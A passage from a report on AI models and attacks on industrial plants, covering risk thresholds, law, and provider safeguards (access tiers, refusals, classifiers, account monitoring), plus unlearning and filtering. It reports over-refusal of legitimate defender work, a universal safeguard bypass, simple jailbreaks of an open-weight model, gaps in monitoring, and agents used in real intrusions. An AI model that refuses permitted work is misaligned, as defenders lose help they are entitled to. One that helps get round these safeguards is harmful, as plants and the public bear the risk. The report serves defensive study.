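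OpenAI gives some ratings as a precaution because of this kind of uncertainty. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes "treating" all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High. A precaution can make sense even when the model probably lacks the ability. The developer should add safeguards when *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the model has the ability, *L* is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is what they cost. With a 10% chance, $500 million in prevented harm and safeguards that cost $20 million (all invented figures), the expected benefit is $50 million, so the safeguards are worth adding.

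A precautionary rating therefore means that the developer is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold, which is easy to miss when the rating is reported without that context. By August, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold", wording that doesn't mention precaution. Test results are a better basis for estimating the risk to plants than the number of models rated High.

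### The case for an industrial threshold

A general cyber rating could miss a model's ability to do the engineering that turns access into physical harm. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 nearly always managed this step and the other four models usually failed at it, but nothing in the definitions of High and Critical distinguishes GPT-5.5 from the others.

The way evaluators score difficulty has the same gap. Irregular's SOLVE+ rates each step of a scenario on five security skills, from finding flaws to deceiving people, and then adds a separate score for planning across the whole operation. Without the planning part, a scenario whose *n* steps have difficulties *s*₁ to *s*ₙ scores

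*S* = ln(e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

so that the hardest step largely sets the total. Two steps rated 3.0 give 3.7, which Irregular classes as easy. Suppose the attacker must also work out how to overfill a tank behind an independent float switch, and that this step deserves a 7.0. The total becomes 7.0, which is hard. If nobody rates the engineering, the scenario stays at 3.7, and a model that completes the two security steps appears to have done everything.

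Irregular left out ordinary programming because other tests cover it, and actions that require being near the target because AI can't do them. It could also leave out control engineering, since tests such as PLCBench cover that. But a developer would then have to run PLCBench or a similar test, and decide in advance what score should cause concern.

An attacker may also need little besides engineering help, as with the exposed controllers in Poland and the United States. A model too weak at finding flaws to be rated High could still explain which setting would ruin a compressor. At the top of the scale, a future model might be much better than Astra at controlling an unfamiliar process and still receive the same rating.

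Defenders of general thresholds can reply that these take effect earlier than industrial ones would. At most well-run plants, an attacker has to break into networks first, and models learned to do that before they learned to control processes. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, three months before any model finished AISI's industrial range and six months before Zhou and colleagues published PLCBench, so a separate industrial threshold would probably have triggered the same safeguards later.

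Some attacks on industrial systems use ordinary security skills on different software. Dragos gave an unnamed leading model access to a mock power plant and almost no information about it. Help Net Security quotes a Dragos executive as saying that the model identified the operational technology (OT) equipment on its own, then found two zero-days in the engineering software for protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when there is a fault. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic for tripping breakers. A general cybersecurity threshold plainly covers the skill of finding such flaws. The model had not shown that it could predict how changing a setting would affect a grid, but it had found information that an engineer would need to make that prediction.

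A developer can also set restrictions specific to infrastructure without defining a separate capability level for it. International Business Times reports that GPT-6 Cyber has limits on requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure and essential services.

The reply is convincing about when safeguards should begin, but less so about what they should cover. Safeguards designed around exploits may let through a question about pressure limits, which looks like an ordinary question from an engineer and usually is one. A separate rating, however, could push developers to restrict help that plant operators need. Requiring an industrial test within the existing cyber category might work better than adding another level. The test would use real controllers, a simulated process and an independent safety system. From the result, a developer could learn whether its safeguards need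 to cover engineering advice as well as exploits, even after the overall rating has reached the top.

### Duties that bind by law

The European Union's AI Act has bound developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A model falls under the strictest rules by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate and secure it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

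Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code defines it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by making such attacks much easier for people who could not have managed them before. Each signatory must set its own thresholds by defining tiers of risk and deciding which it will accept.

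EU law deals with plants most directly through its reporting rules. The Act counts a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. Under the code, a developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in such a disruption, compared with ten days for a death. However, a developer can only report what it learns. At Monterrey, the link to the models came to light because a security company recovered the attacker's files.

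California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

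California's definition of catastrophic risk is poorly suited to attacks on plants. It requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and much of the cost of a blackout is lost business rather than damaged property. A cyberattack also counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which an intruder directs the model through each stage, as at Monterrey, would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it caused. EU law does not exclude attacks because a person directed the model.

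The legal force of OpenAI's promises depends on which document contains them. OpenAI says the *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document that fulfils its duty under SB 53, and promises there not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) says includes practices that go beyond the law. California could therefore more easily penalise OpenAI for releasing a model against its published rules than for continuing to train one.

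New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

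## Safeguards on models offered as a service

A developer that rates a model High or Critical usually still wants to sell it, so it needs safeguards that stop attackers without hindering engineers. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, every request passes through its service. The developer can check who the customer is, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers automatically, monitor accounts over time, and close any that are misused. Anthropic, for example, combines access controls, safety training, automatic screening and later review of customers' activity.

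### One question from two people

Dual use makes these safeguards harder to design. Suppose a new engineer at a waterworks finds an industrial gateway on a network diagram and asks a model what it does. An intruder in the waterworks' office network could find the same gateway and ask the identical question. A correct answer that helps the engineer do her job would also tell the intruder where to go next, as happened at Monterrey.

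The same security question can come from someone protecting a system or someone attacking it, and nothing in the question shows which. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example from ordinary security work, in which somebody who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to fix the code or break into it. Safeguards therefore depend on information from outside the question, such as who holds the account or what else that person has asked.

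### Identity and access tiers

Anyone can open an ordinary account and use a model with all its safeguards in place. Developers relax some safeguards for customers who can show that they do defensive work.

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers and a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

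By August, OpenAI was offering this access through Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the automatic screening from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models for finding flaws and testing exploits. Customers must verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements. According to OpenAI's help pages, they may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

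Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview more narrowly. In April it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had similar models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It says the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for paying customers. Since October it has had three tiers, available on Mythos models from 5.1 onwards and on Opus and Sonnet models from 5.5 onwards. Applicants describe their organisation and security work, and confirm that they have the security controls their tier requires.

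An identity check shows who applied for an account, but not what that person will do with it or who is using it a month later. An intruder who has taken over an engineer's computer may also control the engineer's account. An approved account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make their accounts harder to steal.

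### Trained refusal

Next, the request reaches the model, which developers have trained to decline some requests, such as a request to steal passwords. The model can base a refusal on the whole conversation and, when it works as an agent, on the results of the commands it has run. But it can't check what a user claims about their job or their permission to test a system.

OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login:

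| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the automatic screening raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's training alone was enough to block nearly all of these requests. The test contains only advanced requests, so it provides little evidence about Blue's value for routine defensive work. It also measures whether a model responds, not whether the response works.

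OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, which refuses almost everything in this test, so the large difference between their results comes mostly from what OpenAI trained each model to refuse rather than what each can do. Further training can remove refusals, which matters most for models that people can download and modify.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate model that screens text for signs of misuse. It can block a request before the main model answers, or block an answer containing harmful material that wasn't evident from the request. Anthropic added classifiers that check each request for prohibited or high-risk security content when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

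Anthropic blocks two kinds of activity on its Opus and Sonnet models. The first is almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The second also has defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, and customers can apply to have this second block lifted. Questions about what a gateway does or how much pressure a pipe can take resemble neither kind.

A classifier that did cover such questions would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people ask about industrial gateways in a month and 10 of them are intruders. The classifier flags 90% of the intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It then flags 9 intruders and about 1,000 people with legitimate reasons to ask, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In general, the share of correct flags is

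*P* = *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*w*)

where *s* is the share of intruders among those asking, *d* is the chance of flagging an intruder, and *w* is the chance of wrongly flagging anybody else. When intruders are this rare, *w* matters much more than *d*. Catching all 10 intruders would barely change the result, but cutting wrong flags to 0.1% would raise the share of correct ones to about 8%.

Blocking these questions would also achieve little, because the intruder can read the gateway's manual. Screening is more useful for requests for working exploits. If only 1,000 people ask for one and 10 of them are intruders, the same classifier flags 9 intruders and about 10 others, so nearly half its flags are correct. The harm from answering is also greater. Developers can therefore reasonably concentrate on exploits, although this leaves engineering advice mostly unscreened.

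Safeguards also block legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates across the leading models. AppSec Santa describes how Claude Code refused to discuss a worm that was attacking Claude Code itself. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a similar block, after which Helton applied to Anthropic's verification programme and got approval a few days later. That delay is minor for a researcher but could be far too long for a utility with an intruder in its network.

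In a letter that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic told an approved firm that it might still run into false alarms, which it could report through a form. Ransomware development stays blocked for everyone, including approved firms.

Developers can also choose how strict to make a classifier. Anthropic set a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models, so the classifiers also block requests that are further from clear misuse. This makes harmful requests less likely to get through, but it also blocks more harmless ones.

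### Monitoring an account over time

An engineer and an intruder may start with the same question, but their later requests will probably differ. The engineer might ask how to back up a gateway's settings, while the intruder might ask for a list of likely passwords. A provider can see this difference if it looks at the whole account.

In the invented example, suppose each person makes ten requests and the provider's staff review only accounts with at least three flags. If false alarms are independent, about 11 innocent accounts reach three flags, along with all 10 intruders. Nearly half of the accounts reviewed then belong to intruders, compared with fewer than 1% when staff follow up every flag on a single request.

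In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. Someone who tests plants' security for a living may trigger a flag with almost every request. If the same 1,000 people cause all the false alarms, waiting for three flags before acting removes hardly any of those alarms. Verification helps because these people are the most likely to apply for it, and the provider can then treat their flags differently. But a verified account that is stolen or belongs to a dishonest user also attracts less suspicion.

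Monitoring also requires records, but some organisations have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. OpenAI says it may limit these organisations' access to its more permissive models. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for its verification programme, excludes them unless they make separate arrangements. OpenAI also says it may know less about who is using a model through another company's platform, and why. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, Anthropic offers its verification programme only to customers that have an additional set of safeguards.

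No provider can see what a customer does with a competitor's model. The Monterrey attacker divided the work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes another attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. Each service may have received only requests that looked fairly harmless.

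### Suspension and the response to Monterrey

The last step is to close the account. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved in the Mexican campaign. It said the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, and called this kind of work "inherently dual use" because people investigating a breach do it too. That description is fair, and a classifier designed to detect exploits would probably not have blocked the work. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by then. OpenAI says it began safety training specifically for cybersecurity with GPT-5.2, so the safeguards in newer models did not apply to these requests.

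The article included no comment from Anthropic, whose model had done most of the technical work. The campaign ended about two months before Anthropic introduced its new classifiers with Opus 4.7, so the case doesn't show whether those classifiers would have stopped it.

Suspending an attacker's account does not remove the scripts and plans they already have. The attacker can open another account, switch to another provider, or run a model without a provider. Identity checks make it harder to open another account, but they are weakest for ordinary accounts.

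Suspension may also come too late. The model in Booz Allen's laboratory took about 16 minutes to reach the control network. Even if OpenAI reviewed customers' accounts within 30 minutes, the time it allows for its most serious internal alerts, an attack that fast could reach the controllers first. Automatic blocking is quicker, but it could mistakenly cut off a utility's security team during an incident.

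### Whether small utilities and control-system makers can get in

Plant engineers can get answers to most of their questions without special access. Anthropic says everyday secure programming does not require it either. The access programmes matter when a utility wants to test its own defences or a controller manufacturer wants to search its code for flaws.

Project Glasswing began mainly with large technology companies. The launch partners Anthropic named include Microsoft, Google, the chip maker NVIDIA, the security company CrowdStrike and one bank, JPMorganChase. None of the launch partners is a utility or mainly a maker of industrial controllers.

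In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power and water. Many are vendors whose software other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company whose controllers run thousands of plants might meet that threshold, but a small town's waterworks would not. The announcement doesn't name the new partners, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any of them make PLCs.

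Choosing vendors is sensible because one fix to a widely used controller can protect every plant that installs the fix, but it doesn't help a waterworks that has left a factory password on its controller.

OpenAI has made a more direct offer to small operators. In September, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Priority goes to operators of essential services, including water systems and electric grids, and to others with few security resources. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, plus access and technical help, to states and utilities affected by the summer's attacks on American water systems. It says teams used this help to find and fix problems while water service continued.

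It is unclear how many small utilities have joined. OpenAI says that 2,000 organisations and workspaces have Daybreak access, but the examples it gives are security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. It also reports that utilities serving more than half of the US population took part in a meeting that week. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure counts attendance at a meeting. A few large utilities can serve many people, so the figure is weak evidence of how many small ones took part. OpenAI aims to spend the money within six months, and hasn't said what a utility would pay after that.

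Access also does little for a utility that has nobody to act on the results. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat information among American public bodies, to give an initial group of water and public-sector defenders training and practical help along with the models. A utility could also hire a security company that already has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that approved partners use the models on a customer's behalf and don't pass the access on. This may suit a small utility best, if it can afford the partner.

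Outside the United States, help may come through a national agency. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland have access, and that Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in one maker's router software. It then confirmed that the maker's fixes blocked attacks it had already observed. Utilities that use those routers could benefit without access to any model.

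### How well the safeguards hold

In April, OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for the models it was selling and expected versions of them to suffice for more powerful ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI then took six hours to develop a universal bypass for the cyber safeguards on the next model, GPT-5.5, and could not verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem.

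The six hours are a poor estimate of how long an ordinary attacker would need, because AISI's testers are specialists and presumably didn't have to worry about losing their accounts. But once one skilled person finds a bypass, many others who could not have found it can use it. The result is from the spring of 2026, and OpenAI has since changed its models and safeguards, so bypassing those of a current model could take more or less time.

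Anthropic was less confident than OpenAI. It wrote in June that releasing Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone would require very robust safeguards, which no developer it knew of had yet built. Developers use access tiers partly because safeguards are not yet robust enough. An ordinary customer who can't use a specialised model but bypasses the ordinary model's classifiers gets only the ordinary model's abilities.

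Evaluators often switch safeguards off when they test a model's attack skill, so these tests don't measure how well the safeguards work. After two incidents during such tests in the summer, OpenAI stressed that the test settings did not reflect ordinary use. OpenAI has given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate both its safeguards and its abilities.

Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate for requests about industrial equipment. PLCBench comes closest, but Zhou and colleagues didn't report how many of the failed runs were refusals. On the two controllers that were easy to reach, agents changed a value tied to the process in 114 of 120 runs, so refusals stopped at most six of those runs before that point. Zhou and colleagues had truthfully told the agents that they were working in an authorised test environment. The models might have refused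 more often if the request had been openly malicious.

Claude Sonnet 5 changed such a value in 22 of its 24 runs on these two controllers. Anthropic's verification programme covered Sonnet 5 before October, which implies that its classifiers did too. Unless the researchers had an exemption, the classifiers rarely stopped an agent from interfering with a simulated plant. This is less surprising given that engineers also write new values to controllers as part of their normal work.

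In the Frenos study of attack plans, the three best models succeeded in about nine attempts out of ten, according to Yeni Şafak, so they refused at most about one request in ten.

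## Open-weight models and removing dangerous knowledge

Apart from trained refusal, all of these safeguards work only because requests pass through the developer's computers. With an open-weight model, users download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer never sees their requests, so it can't screen them, and there is no account to monitor or close. The refusals come with the download, but somebody who has the parameters can often reverse them easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

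A developer also can't recall a model after releasing it. It can delete the file from its website, but other people can pass on the copies they already have. When a company finds a gap in the safeguards of a hosted model, it can close the gap for every user at once. But releasing an improved version of an open-weight model doesn't disable the old one, and an attacker will use whichever is more helpful.

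The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. After an evaluation with selected security partners, it released the model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

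A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of other open-weight models. Stronger refusals would have deterred casual misuse at most.

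### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI's comparison, published in July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February. On The Last Ones, the simulated office network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

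The other model in the comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even at release. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open-weight models in general.

AISI considers the result from the simulated network weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks, because it has few such networks. A model that stalls on one may lack a particular security skill, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. Only 8 of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. AISI didn't adapt its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gave no separate figures for its industrial range.

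The gap in months between open-weight and closed models can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every *d* months, a model that is *g* months behind has a horizon 2^(−*g*/*d*) times as long. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, an open-weight model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks 55% to 36% as long as those the best closed models can handle. If the doubling time fell to three months, a four-month gap would lower the figure to 40%.

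Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated GLM-5.2 on par with Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. The research firm Lyptus estimated a gap of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models conflict. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry places it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which would predate Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues treat it as comparable to Mythos Preview, which came out only four months before it. Barry relies on an index of cyber ability, whereas Fasano and colleagues emphasise building complete exploits, and a model could be ahead on one and behind on the other.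 AISI had warned that its own result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

Preliminary tests of another model suggest that open-weight models may take longer to catch up on the hardest work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. But in a test on 41 known browser flaws, it never wrote an exploit that ran an attacker's code, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20.

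Open-weight models are cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model. An attacker who can check the results could make up for some lack of skill with more attempts.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be different for industrial equipment. When given ready-made tools, the open-weight Qwen3.5 did well on the live substation tasks in CritBench, but the open-weight models in PLCBench were far behind GPT-5.5.

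### Unlearning in a trained model

A developer who can't control a model after release could try to ensure that it lacks dangerous knowledge. Filtering removes documents on a subject before training, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer answers from what it learned about the subject. If the model is already trained, unlearning takes far less compute, because filtering would require training it again from the beginning.

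Each layer of a model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which are the intermediate results of the model's processing. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark in 2024 changes the activations for text about dangerous subjects and leaves the rest unchanged.

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected a "forget" set of relevant passages from the code site GitHub, and a "retain" set of ordinary Wikipedia text. They then told the model in one prompt that it was a novice at a subject such as penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), and in another that it was an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gave a direction, *h*, that leads from expertise towards ignorance. Finally, they kept one copy of the model unchanged and trained another to make this quantity as small as possible:

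*L* = ‖*M*(*x*) − (*M*₀(*x*) + *ch*)‖² + *α*‖*M*(*y*) − *M*₀(*y*)‖²

Here *M* and *M*₀ are the activations of the changing and unchanged copies, *x* is a forget passage, *y* is a retain passage, *c* sets how far training pushes towards ignorance, and *α* sets the weight given to preserving other knowledge. If an activation were a single number with the value 2 and *ch* were −6, training would push it towards −4 on forget passages. On retain passages, training would keep each activation close to its original value.

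Li and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Random guessing gives 25% on all three tests.

| Model | Biology questions (WMDP) | Cyber questions (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

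The method brought scores on dangerous subjects close to chance, and general knowledge fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points. However, Zephyr-7B lost much of its introductory knowledge of computer security, but kept its college-level computer science. A technician at a small waterworks who is learning to secure a network would need this introductory material. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and gave little indication of which security knowledge to keep.

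The removal withstood prompts specially constructed to extract the knowledge, though Li and colleagues tried this with only one question from each subject. They designed the method for closed models, whose users can't change the parameters. Protections are harder to maintain in open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that such training can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters on a small batch of text. This suggests that the knowledge often stays in the model and that unlearning mainly stops the model from expressing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, treats this as an open question.

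### Filtering before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned the material would be harder to tamper with. The material was biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms and set aside any that contained at least two, about 8% of the main collection. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then review those documents and return the harmless ones. Most documents never reached the classifier, so filtering required less than 1% of the computing used for training.

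The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the original. In one version, they removed every document the word search caught. In another, they also used the classifier for the last part of training, which let them keep nearly half of the documents the word search alone would have removed from that part.

The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers one at a time. They did somewhat better than chance when all four options were visible, perhaps because they could guess from the wording. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology quiz. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

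Filtering was also far more durable than the methods applied after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times what the other protections withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened one of the other protections but had no effect on the filtered models. This matters for open-weight models because companies often train them further on their own documents and could accidentally remove a protection.

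Still, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Restoring the knowledge took more training after filtering than after unlearning, but a well-funded group could train for much longer. The models were also small and deliberately weak by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters.

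Filtering also did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered ones. Adding a protection after training helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the information.

### Why security and engineering are harder to remove

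O'Brien and colleagues think their method can apply to other subjects, but tested it only on biology. The biology they filtered has a specialised vocabulary, so a word search can find it while flagging less than 10% of the text. Control engineering uses words such as pump, valve, pressure and limit, which also appear in plumbing guides and physics homework. A good classifier could separate a report on an attack from a maintenance manual, but the manual may be more useful to someone attacking a plant.

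Security text overlaps with ordinary computing in the same way. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that reviewers judged 20 of the 128 WMDP cyber questions they checked to be harmless, including one about which command compresses files. A model that forgot only the dangerous material should answer the harmless questions as well as before and score 25% on the rest by guessing. The model in that paper started at 58%, so its ideal score after unlearning is (108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58)/128, or about 30%. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B gives about 28%. Its score of 24.9% after unlearning suggests that the 2024 method also removed some harmless computing knowledge.

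Newer methods are more precise, but their results vary widely. In tests of unlearning on cyber knowledge, *AGT^AO* (2026) reports that one method cut a model's score in college computer science from 50 to 15. Guessing would score 25, so that method had probably damaged the model's ability to answer questions at all. The paper's own method kept the score at 51. Some other methods left the dangerous fact in the answer in garbled form.

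The choice of forget set also matters. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that a forget set drawn from CTFTime, a website about hacking competitions, caused a large drop in general ability. Forget sets written by a language model worked about as well as those chosen by experts.

These tests mostly use small models and quizzes, so they measure whether a model can recall facts about security. An agent without those facts may still be able to attack a network, because much of the work is reading code, trying things and interpreting errors. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. If so, filtering the pretraining text more strictly between the two versions would not have affected the source of the improvement that made Z.ai delay the release. Filtering might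 still have limited the improvement, because the later training probably relied on knowledge in the base model, but that knowledge would include how to program.

Models can also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Somebody who knows the size of a village water tank and how fast it fills can calculate when it will overflow. An engineer does the same calculation to decide where to put the float switch. Removing a model's ability to predict how a process fails would also make it useless for preventing the failure.

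An attacker can supply much of the knowledge a model lacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in a popular browser from fixes the browser's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. Filtering can hardly remove documents newer than the model. At Monterrey, Claude consulted the gateway manufacturer's documentation during the intrusion, and a model with no prior knowledge of the product could have done the same.

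O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little when it only repeats what a search tool finds, because a person could use the tool directly. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is less reassuring about an attack on a plant, where the model can also explain how an intruder's stolen drawings relate to each other.

Filtering could still be worthwhile for narrow material that few engineers need, such as finished attack programs for particular controllers. It would slow down novices who don't know what to look for. But it is unlikely to protect industrial plants nearly as well as it might protect against biological weapons, because engineers and programmers need most of the knowledge involved. Li and colleagues recognised this problem in cybersecurity and suggested giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users the original, which is possible only if the developer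 keeps the original private.

### The case for open weights

A utility may have good reasons to want a model it can run itself. Assante and Lee describe intruders looking for a utility's network diagrams, control programs and alarm settings in the first stage of an attack. Sending these files to an AI provider creates another copy for an attacker to steal, and the utility's rules or contracts may forbid it. With an open-weight model, the files don't have to leave the site, and the model can work on a network with no internet connection.

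eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes this argument for organisations whose code, logs or vulnerability reports can't easily leave their internal systems. It adds that they must then manage access, monitoring and testing themselves. A large power company could do this. A small waterworks probably couldn't, and it might not be able to run the best models at all. Even at one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Smaller models need less, but they are also less capable.

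Defenders can also use an open-weight model in an emergency without waiting for an application to be approved. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Most waterworks are more like the hospital than like Hugging Face, whose staff work with these models every day.

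AISI lists other benefits, including lower costs, a model that no provider can change or withdraw, and safety research that requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how removing training text changes a model's behaviour. Such research would be much harder through a provider's service.

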